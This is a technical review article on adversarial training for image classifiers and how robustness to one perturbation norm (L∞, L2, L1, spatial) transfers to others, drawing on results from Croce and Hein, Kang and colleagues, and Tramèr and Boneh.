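# Generalization of adversarial training to unseen threat models

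## Perturbation sets, adversarial training and how robustness is scored

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. The trainer decides in advance which kinds of input alteration to prepare for, searches for the most damaging one for each training example, and trains the model to give the correct answer on the altered example. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" and "truck". A real attacker may use a kind of alteration that was left out of training, which researchers call an unseen, or unforeseen, attack.

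### Adversarial examples and perturbation sets

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine-learning system err. In the standard case, the attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts a person would not notice, and the classifier's answer changes, for example from "cat" to "truck".

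The definition must limit the attacker's changes, because an attacker who could do anything might paste a photograph of a truck over the cat, and "truck" would then be the right answer. Researchers fix a perturbation set, the collection of changes the attacker may make. If x is the original image, y its true label and δ the change, then x + δ is an adversarial example when δ belongs to the set and the classifier's answer for x + δ is not y. The set should contain only changes that preserve the true label, and most sets have a size limit, called the radius and written ε. A set can also contain changes other than small additions to pixel values, such as all rotations up to some angle. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) point out in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the plus sign in x + δ then stands for a more complicated operation than addition.

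Papers on unseen attacks usually say "threat model" when they mean the perturbation set, but in security work the term also covers the attacker's goals and knowledge. The usual assumption about knowledge is the white-box setting, the hardest for the defender, in which the attacker has the model's weights and knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues justify this with an old principle from cryptography, that a defender cannot reasonably expect the design of a system to stay secret. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse is not always true.

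### Three norms on one image

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, and three norms dominate this literature. For a change δ to an image, the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All changes whose norm is at most ε form a "ball". In three dimensions, the L2 ball is round, the L∞ ball is a cube, and the L1 ball is an octahedron.

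CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is the most common test bed. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total, scaled here from 0 to 1. Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The common radii are 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, which Croce and Hein (2022) use in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*.

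An attacker with the L∞ radius can change every value by up to eight levels (8/255, or about 0.031). Moving all 3,072 values by that much gives a change with an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, about 1.74, and an L1 length of 8/255 × 3,072, about 96.4. These lengths are more than three times the L2 radius and eight times the L1 radius. The table compares this change with three others.

| Change to the image | L∞ size (limit 0.031) | L2 size (limit 0.5) | L1 size (limit 12) |
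|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Every value moves by 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four black pixels turn white | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Each ball allows some changes that the others forbid. The L∞ attacker can put a faint pattern over the whole picture, while the L1 attacker can repaint a few pixels completely. The balls also overlap. For example, a change of L2 length 0.5 spread evenly over 255 or more colour values lies inside the L∞ ball too, because no value moves by more than 8/255.

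No single L∞ radius can usefully cover all the perturbation sets. The radius would have to be 0.5 to contain the L2 ball, and an attacker could then turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are a crude model of what real attackers do. They defend using them because the definition is precise enough for others to test robustness claims against it, and because a model that fails even against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

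### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Let θ be the model's weights, S the perturbation set and L the loss, a number that grows as the model puts less probability on the correct label. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

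min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights for which even that change does little harm.

In practice, an attack finds a damaging δ for each batch of images, and the trainer then updates the weights as if x + δ were an ordinary training image. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) justify this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* using Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point where it reaches that maximum. The trainer can therefore find the worst δ first and then differentiate the loss there. The theorem assumes an exact solution, but attacks find only an approximate one, so the case for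 the method is empirical.

If the loss is small for every δ in S, no perturbation in S causes a wrong prediction. This guarantee does not cover perturbations outside S, because S is the only part of the formula that describes the attacker.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which descends on the negative of the loss and so increases the loss. The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point in the perturbation set, then repeats three steps.

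1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and how quickly.
2. Take a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest for the norm in use. For L∞, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For L2 the step follows the gradient itself. For L1 it goes to the value or values with the largest gradients.
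3. Project back: if the step has left the perturbation set, replace the result with the nearest point inside it. For L∞ this means clipping each value's change to the range from −ε to ε.

Suppose ε is 8/255, the step size is 2/255, and a colour value is already 7/255 above its original value. If the next gradient step increases it again, it reaches 9/255 above the original, and the projection brings it back to 8/255.

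PGD can show that a model is vulnerable by finding an image that fools it, but a failed search doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed such an image. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of images on which no allowed change succeeds. Calculating that share exactly is intractable for networks of useful size.

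### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

The bound can be very loose when a model's gradients are useless to the attacker, a condition called gradient masking. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a thousand changes none of its decisions, so every adversarial example remains. But the classifier's stated confidence rises to nearly 100%, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD makes no progress. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists other causes, including operations with no derivative, random transformations of the input, and very long computations. It also lists symptoms: an attack that ignores gradients beats one that uses them with full access to the model, a single-step attack beats a many-step one, a larger radius does not bring more success, or an attack with no limit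 on the radius sometimes fails. If a model shows any of these symptoms, some of its apparent robustness is probably due to the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual loss function, and wrote a version that halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs this improved PGD twice, once with the usual loss and once with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. It also runs an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly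 under all four attacks.

AutoAttack became the usual evaluation because it needs no tuning by a defence's developers and showed that many reported robust accuracies were too high. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models with no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then adopted it for its public leaderboard of robust models. AutoAttack's designers call it a minimal test, and an attack tailored to a particular defence may still do better. It also covers only norm balls, initially L∞ and L2, and later L1. Researchers use separate attacks for rotations, warps and colour shifts, and a robust accuracy measured with one attack is less trustworthy than one measured with four, as in AutoAttack.

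### From attacks to scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack, and it can be interpreted only if the perturbation set and radius are stated. For example, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tests CIFAR-10 models at an L2 radius of 1, twice the usual 0.5, so its L2 figures are not directly comparable with those on RobustBench.

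Results from several attacks can be combined in different ways. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies over a stated list of attacks. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack on the list. Laidlaw and colleagues also report an unseen mean accuracy, the average over only the attacks whose perturbation sets were not used in training.

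The following results, for ten images and four attacks, are invented.

| Image | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Rotation | Right under all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
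| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 7 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 8 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 9 | right | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| **Score** | **90%** | **80%** | **70%** | **60%** | **70%** | **10%** |

The average accuracy is 70% and the union accuracy is 10%. If training used only L∞ attacks, accuracy on the unseen attacks averages about 67% (the mean of 70%, 60% and 70%). Image 10 is misclassified under every attack because the model already misclassifies the clean image, and an attack may always leave an image unchanged. For the same reason, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

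A second model might fail on images 8, 9 and 10 under every attack and on no other images. Its average accuracy is also 70%, and so is its union accuracy. An attacker who can try all four attacks on each image defeats the first model on nine images in ten and the second on three in ten. Tramèr and Boneh prefer the union measure for security because it describes an adversary who picks the worst perturbation for each input. They grant that the average shows more clearly how robustness to one type of perturbation trades off against robustness to another. The average also naturally suits a defender who knows how often each attack will occur, but defenders seldom know this.

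Adding weak attacks can also inflate the average. A fifth attack that causes no new errors would raise the average in the table from 70% to 74% and leave the union accuracy at 10%. Adding attacks cannot raise the union accuracy, so authors who choose the attacks have less room to make a model look robust with it. In these papers, "worst-case" sometimes means the union accuracy and sometimes the accuracy against the single most damaging attack, which is 60% in the table.

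### When the attacker leaves the set

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe the problem using two lists of attacks, those the trainer knows about and those that occur once the model is in use. The trainer has full knowledge when the lists are identical and none when they share nothing. They consider partial knowledge the realistic case for image classification, since an attacker can use familiar norm-bounded attacks as well as ones nobody has described yet.

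An adversarial example from outside the perturbation set does not refute a defence's robustness claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a paper claims robustness to L2 changes up to 1.5, an L∞ attack that succeeds with a larger L2 change has not broken the defence, although it may show that the defence is of little practical use. This matters to whoever deploys the model, because an attacker need not stay within the set used in training. Because perturbation sets overlap, and a network's behaviour on one kind of change may carry over to another, the loss of protection outside the training set could be anywhere from slight to total. Measuring that loss for a given pair of sets requires training a model on one and attacking it with the other.

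## What training against one norm does for robustness in the others

Training against L∞ changes protects a classifier fairly well against small L2 changes but hardly at all against L1 changes. A short calculation with the model's gradient explains much of this.

### The gradient and the dual norm

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image. A small change δ raises the loss by about the dot product g·δ. The attacker looks for the δ inside the norm ball that makes this product largest. That δ points in the same direction as a PGD step for that norm, and the gain is as follows.

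- For L∞, ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which is the gradient's L1 norm.
- For L2, ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.
- For L1, where the whole budget goes to one value, ε times the largest absolute entry, which is the gradient's L∞ norm.

To a first approximation, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the norm of the gradient, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the change. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. L∞ training therefore reduces the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, but doesn't separately stop that sum from being concentrated in a few colour values.

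Two gradients for a CIFAR-10 image can both have an L1 norm of 1 even if one has 3,072 equal entries, one for each colour value, and the other has 100 equal entries and zeros elsewhere.

| Increase in loss (first-order) | Spread over 3,072 values | Concentrated on 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2 attack, radius 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| L1 attack, radius 12 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

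L∞ training penalises both gradients equally, but an L2 attacker gains more than five times as much from the concentrated gradient as from the other, and an L1 attacker gains about 31 times as much.

L1 training has the opposite weakness, because it reduces only the largest gradient entry. Suppose every non-zero entry is 0.01. The L1 attacker gains 0.12 whether there are 100 such entries or 3,072, but the L∞ attacker gains 0.031 with 100 entries and 0.96 with 3,072.

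The calculation is approximate. The gradient changes as the attacker moves away from the original image, which is why PGD takes many steps. Colour values must also stay between 0 and 1, so an L1 attacker with a budget of 12 has to spread it over at least twelve values.

The same reasoning bounds how badly transfer can fail. If the training ball must be scaled up by a factor of k to contain the unseen attack's ball, the first-order gain from the unseen attack is at most k times the gain from the training attack. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, k is 2.3 when a model trained on L1 attacks faces L2 attacks, and 32 when a model trained on L∞ attacks faces L1 attacks.

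*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares the volume shared by an L∞ and an L2 ball with the volume of each ball, and concludes that a defence covering only the L∞ ball is unlikely to work against L2 attacks. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, about a fifth of the L2 ball lies inside the L∞ ball. But shared volume measures how often a random perturbation from one ball also falls in the other, and attackers don't choose perturbations at random. In Croce and Hein's *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), most of the L1 ball's volume lay inside the L∞ ball at the radii they used, yet L1 attacks still found very different images from L∞ attacks.

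### Nine combinations on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein trained ResNet-18 models against one norm at a time, three for each norm, and attacked every model in all three norms with the two versions of improved PGD from AutoAttack. The table gives the mean accuracies in per cent.

| Training norm | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
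| L2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The standard deviation over the three runs was at most 1.8 points for each attack, much smaller than most of the differences. The same network with ordinary training scored 0.0% under every attack, so even the 6.3% is some protection, though too little to be useful.

The next table shows each transferred accuracy divided by the accuracy of the model trained on the attacking norm. It also gives k, the factor by which the training ball must grow to contain the attacker's ball once colour values are kept between 0 and 1.

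| Training norm, then attack | Growth needed (k) | Accuracy | Share of the specialist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, then L2 | 2.3 | 64.9 | 94% |
| L2, then L∞ | 3.5 | 27.3 | 57% |
| L2, then L1 | 6.9 | 25.3 | 43% |
| L1, then L∞ | 8.0 | 22.1 | 46% |
| L∞, then L2 | 15.9 | 59.7 | 87% |
| L∞, then L1 | 31.9 | 6.3 | 11% |

Transfer gets worse as k rises, except that L∞ training protects against L2 attacks far better than its k would suggest. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because k describes the worst gradient that training could leave behind, and a real network's gradient is probably less concentrated. With the 100-value gradient above, the L2 attacker gains only 1.6 times as much as the L∞ attacker, while the L1 attacker gains nearly four times as much, which shows how L2 robustness can survive while L1 robustness collapses. Croce and Hein did not report how concentrated their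 networks' gradients were. Their looser explanation is that L∞ and L1 attacks produce very different changes, and L2 lies between them.

A larger network made little difference to the L∞-trained model's accuracy under L1. With a wider, 28-layer network and a somewhat different training loss, the model scored 52.0% under L∞, 59.7% under L2 and 9.1% under L1. Croce and Hein also tested five L∞-trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard on 1,000 images each. Between the weakest and the strongest, L∞ accuracy rose from 50.9% to 65.6% and L2 accuracy from 59.4% to 66.9%, but L1 accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 8.1%, and none of the five exceeded 10.8% under L1. Briefly fine-tuning a model on the missing norm recovers much of the missing robustness but lowers L∞ accuracy somewhat.

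### How the radius decides what counts as transfer

The figure of about 60% for L2 attacks on L∞-trained models holds at a radius of 0.5. A different L∞-trained network, which Laidlaw and colleagues attacked at radius 1, scored 19.2%. The networks also differ in other ways, so the larger radius may not explain the whole drop, but a large drop is expected. To first order, doubling the radius doubles the attacker's gain. A smaller share of the L2 ball also lies inside the L∞ ball. To fit inside the L∞ ball, an evenly spread L2 change of length 1 must be spread over at least 1,017 colour values, a third of the image, compared with 255 for a change of length 0.5.

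In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested each of 87 adversarially trained models against each of 87 attacks. The attacks were of ten types, at many sizes: L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, elastic warps that shift pixels along a smooth field, three attacks that limit the change to an image's JPEG-compressed form, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. The main experiments used ResNet-50 networks and a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection at 224 × 224 pixels.

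Each model was trained against one attack type, up to one maximum size. For each image, training used a random wrong class and a random size below the maximum, then ran 10 attack steps towards that class (30 for elastic warps). The tests used 200 steps. Reaching one particular wrong class is harder than reaching any wrong class, so the accuracies in this grid look high compared with those of Croce and Hein.

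Most of the method concerns how to choose sizes that can be compared across attack types. Kang and colleagues started from a size so small that a model trained against it did about as well as an ordinary model on clean images. They then doubled the size until even a model trained against the attack fell below 25% accuracy, or until people could no longer recognise the pictures. From this range they kept six sizes for each type, chosen so that the accuracies of the specially trained models came as close as possible to those for L∞. A "size four" attack therefore means similar difficulty in each norm, although the numbers look nothing alike:

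| Attack | Size four (colour values from 0 to 1) | Best accuracy with training on that attack |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8/255 | 66.9% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 72.6% |
| L1 | 600 | 68.9% |

They also insisted on calibrating attack sizes against adversarially trained models. An attack on an undefended network usually succeeds after a slight change and never uses the rest of its budget, so an attack with a large budget can look harmless.

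Across the full range of sizes, training against L∞ first raised and then lowered accuracy against L1 attacks. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the same work, gives part of the reason. Training at a radius of about 8 was enough to defend against the L∞ attack in its example, and further hardening reduced clean accuracy. That reduction doesn't hinder an unseen attack, so the attack's success rate climbs. Transfer from L∞ to L2 was even more sensitive to the choice of sizes, and L∞ training looked helpful over one restricted range and harmful over another. A study that reports a single pair of radii can therefore support either conclusion, and each may be correct for the radii used.

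None of the ten types gave general protection. Every model scored low against several attacks it had not been trained on, and only training directly on fog produced a high score against fog.

Kang and colleagues report that scores in their grid are highly correlated across the different norm-bounded attacks. For each pair of attacks, they left out every model trained on either one. The correlation therefore means that, among models trained on something else, such as snow or elastic warps, those that do well against L∞ also tend to do well against L1. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's 6.3%, because L∞ training can still raise L∞ accuracy far more than L1 accuracy.

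### When apparent transfer is a failed attack

Gradient masking is also more likely to distort transfer results than ordinary robust accuracies, because a model can have informative gradients inside its training ball and misleading ones outside it. Kang and colleagues warn that their own numbers may overstate transfer for this reason. They cite an L∞-trained model that looked robust to L2 attacks but lost much of that robustness when another team ran PGD for a million steps.

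The best-known problem case is MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, where Tramèr and Boneh found that L∞ training masks gradients from L2 and L1 attacks. For this reason, Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free search, on their MNIST models. At radii of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1, their L∞-trained model scored 90.0%, 8.4% and 6.0%. The L2-trained and L1-trained models both scored 0.0% under L∞. The L∞-trained model's 8.4% under L2 is far below the 59.7% on CIFAR-10, probably because both the radii and the type of image differ.

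Mathematical guarantees transfer to other norms even less than measured accuracy does. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* examined a group of networks trained to be provably robust in L∞. Attacks in the L2 ball failed on many test images, but the verification method could certify fewer than 1% of them as safe. The networks may well have been robust on some of the images it could not certify.

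### Architecture

Two models with the same L∞ accuracy can differ greatly in L2 accuracy, and the network's design seems to matter. Croce and Hein compared published models trained against L∞ on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Two were ResNet-50s, convolutional networks that build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other. The last row is a ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes of radius up to 3. All figures are percentages.

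| Model | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (first) | 62.9 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (second) | 68.2 | 36.7 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S, L∞-trained | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 3.1 |
| XCiT-S, L∞-trained | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 58.7 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |

The second ResNet-50 and DeiT-S score within about a point of each other under L∞, but DeiT-S scores two and a half times as high under L2. DeiT-S was not trained on L2 attacks, yet it also matches the ResNet-50 that was, although that ResNet-50 was trained at a larger radius than the test used.

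The low L2 scores of the L∞-trained ResNets are consistent with the geometry. On ImageNet, the L∞ ball would have to grow about 64 times to contain the L2 ball, against 16 times on CIFAR-10, so an L2 attacker has more room to exploit a concentrated gradient. But the transformers face the same balls and lose much less. Perhaps their gradients are more spread out after L∞ training, but Croce and Hein neither test this nor offer another explanation. Four models, with training recipes from different research groups, are also a small sample for attributing the difference to architecture alone. The table does show that an L∞ score on ImageNet is a poor predictor of an L2 score. Under L1 attacks the transformers have no advantage, and both architectures score about 3%.

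### A 2026 re-evaluation of leaderboard models

RobustBench's strongest L∞ models have improved since Croce and Hein's tests. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested ten RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, with published L∞ accuracies from 43.2% to 71.1%, against attacks in several norms. A model's lowest accuracy across the norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below its L∞ accuracy. Accuracy was lowest under L1 attacks for every model whose profile he plotted.

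This result agrees in direction with the earlier work, but the size of the drop is hard to trust. The ten models' published L∞ accuracies average about 64%, so a drop of 23.5 points would leave roughly 40% in the worst norm. Croce and Hein measured 8.1% under L1 for a 70-layer network from Gowal and colleagues (2020), and Talluri's list includes a network of the same description. The difference is probably due to the attacks. Talluri's only L1 attack was EAD (2018), at radii from 1 to 10, all below the usual 12. Croce and Hein describe the L1 version of AutoAttack (2021) as stronger than all earlier L1 attacks. For L2, Talluri used two older attacks rather than AutoAttack.

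Talluri also uses the 23.5-point figure inconsistently. The abstract calls it the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section calls it the drop from L∞ accuracy to accuracy under the worst norm, and gives the gap between average and worst case as 11.2 points. The paper has a single author and tests only on CIFAR-10. It is reasonable evidence that recent L∞ models are still weak against L1 attacks, but its 40% figure should not replace the single-digit accuracies that stronger L1 attacks produced at radius 12.

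## Why robustness to one perturbation type can reduce robustness to another

Robustness transfers weakly between norms because training against one attack leaves the model open to another. A stronger claim is that the two kinds of robustness compete, so a model can gain one only by giving up some of the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a small artificial classification problem, then looked for the same conflict in networks trained on images.

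### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues introduced this problem to show that clean accuracy and L∞ robustness can conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 numerical features.

- The strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The d weak features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d, and α is a constant.

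Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2, so η is 0.02. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. If p₀ is also 97.7%, the strong feature alone predicts the label equally well.

An L∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature by that much against the label. This moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200 and cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sum from 97.7% to 2.3%. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, which doesn't change its sign. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1 but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2.

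The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers when each attacker makes the most damaging change allowed.

| Classifier | Clean | L∞, 0.04 | L1, 2 | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% | 48.9% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Both, weighted for the best clean accuracy | 99.5% | 13.3% | 84.1% | 48.7% |
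| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

None of the first three does better on average than the classifier that ignores its input.

### Theorem 1: L∞ against L1

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when every possible model has an average error of at least 1/C across the two, where C is the number of classes. With two classes the threshold is 1/2, the error rate of guessing. (The formula suits only the two-class case. With ten classes it would ask for an average error of just 10%, when guessing gives 90%.)

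Theorem 1 shows that no classifier for this problem can be robust to both L∞ changes of radius 2η and L1 changes of radius 2, because the two attacks produce the same inputs with opposite labels.

1. Write G₊ and G₋ for the distribution of the strong feature when the label is +1 and −1, and H₊ and H₋ for the distribution of the weak features. An untouched positive input comes from (G₊, H₊) and an untouched negative one from (G₋, H₋).
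2. The L∞ attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so H₊ becomes H₋ and the reverse. Positive inputs now look like (G₊, H₋) and negative ones like (G₋, H₊).
3. The L1 attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change of size 2. Positive inputs now look like (G₋, H₊) and negative ones like (G₊, H₋).
4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on an input from (G₊, H₋), and b the probability that it answers +1 on an input from (G₋, H₊). Its accuracy is ½(a + 1 − b) under the L∞ attack and ½(b + 1 − a) under the L1 attack. These add up to exactly 1.

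Average accuracy is therefore 1/2 against these two changes. An attacker may have better ones, so average accuracy is at most 1/2. Union accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy, so it is also at most 1/2. The proof holds for any classifier, so neither a larger network nor more data would raise this limit.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to other pairs of dual norms. They credit earlier results, including conflicts between L∞ and L2 robustness for data on two concentric spheres and between robustness in dual norms for linear classifiers.

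### Theorem 2: L∞ against rotations and translations

For spatial attacks, Tramèr and Boneh place the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the strong feature vary, with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The weak features all follow the same distribution, so rearranging them changes nothing. A small rotation or translation can therefore help the attacker only by moving the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

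A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring the N positions and adding up the remaining weak features, but an L∞ attacker can then defeat it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists L∞ changes but fails when that feature is moved. By Theorem 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 − O(1/√N) across the two attacks, a bound that approaches 1/2 as N grows.

The proof requires an attack that makes the strong feature appear to have the opposite sign, although the attacker can only move it. Suppose the attacker moves it to one of the N positions at random. One moderately large value among N noisy ones is hard to detect, so whichever sign the strong feature had, the result is almost indistinguishable from an input made only of weak features. The attacker can therefore turn an input with a positive strong feature into one that appears to have only weak features,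 and then, with a suitably chosen return move, into one that closely resembles an input with a negative strong feature. The rest follows the counting argument of Theorem 1, with an error due to the imperfect resemblance.

With α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error of at most 8% under the L∞ attack and another has an error of at most 5% under the spatial attack. Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

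The toy problem models rotation more crudely than it models L∞ noise. Its strong feature is recognisable only by position, so moving that feature destroys the information. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels move together, so a cat's ear shifted three pixels to the left still looks like an ear.

### Training one network on two attacks

Tramèr and Boneh then trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, half the usual size, and L1 perturbations of radius 2,000/255, or about 7.8. They trained one model on each attack alone and others on both attacks, using either every adversarial example or only the worst one for each image. The figures are percentages on 1,000 test images.

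| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, every example | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, worst example | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If there were no trade-off, a single network could match each specialist on the attack that specialist was trained against. If its errors on the two attacks also overlapped as much as possible, its union accuracy would equal the lower of the specialists' scores, 66.2%. The best joint model reached 61.1%, about five points lower. With 1,000 images, sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the size of this gap is only approximate.

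*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) expresses union error as the error under the more damaging norm plus an "alignment error", the share of images that survive that norm but fail under the other. For the best joint model, the L1 error is 37.5% and the union error is 38.9%, so the alignment error is only 1.4 points. The L1 attack therefore also breaks nearly every image that the L∞ attack breaks. The joint model falls short because it is weaker than each specialist on that specialist's own attack, by 3.7 points under L1 and 5.3 under L∞. Tramèr and Boneh take the overlap as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly than others, whatever the perturbation.

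Their results are similar for L∞ perturbations combined with rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to three pixels. The best joint model reached 65.7% union accuracy, compared with a ceiling of 71.0% set by the L∞ specialist.

All of these joint models reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the networks were large enough to fit both attacks there. The shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks. The same result would follow if such features exist but 50,000 images are too few to learn them.

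### The MNIST failure

Joint training reduced robustness much more on MNIST. At the radii that Croce and Hein also used on MNIST, the models trained only on L∞, L1 or L2 attacks scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8%, respectively, against the attack they were trained on. The best model trained on all three had a union accuracy of 52.4%, almost 20 points below the lowest of these scores.

Much of this has little to do with a conflict of the kind in Theorem 1. Tramèr and Boneh found threshold filters in the first layer of the L∞-trained network, units that output zero until a pixel's value exceeds about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0 (black) or 1 (white). An L∞ attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filters never switch on. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels well past 0.3 and switch the filters on, but PGD can't identify which pixels to change because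 the filters have zero gradient at a pixel value of 0.

The L∞-trained model therefore looked robust to L2 changes when it wasn't. It scored 78.1% under L2 PGD, higher than the 74.7% of the model trained on L2 PGD, but 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients.

This is a problem for joint training because anything that defeats the training attack lowers the loss. Threshold filters stop the L∞ attack and also keep the L1 and L2 attacks from finding adversarial examples that exist, so the loss falls without a matching gain in L1 and L2 robustness. The model trained only against L2 attacks had a higher training loss but was actually more robust. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several norms, but both take a lot of compute. The MNIST result is poor evidence that L∞, L1 and L2 robustness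 are incompatible, though it is good evidence that PGD training can go wrong.

### Cases where training does harm

None of these CIFAR-10 results shows a model becoming less robust than an undefended one. The undefended network scored 0.0% under both L∞ and L1 attacks, so neither kind of training could lower accuracy under those attacks. Under rotations and translations, the L∞ specialist's accuracy works out to about 9%, slightly above the undefended network's 5.9%. The trade-off here is that one network cannot match two specialists. In other experiments, gaining one kind of robustness did lower another.

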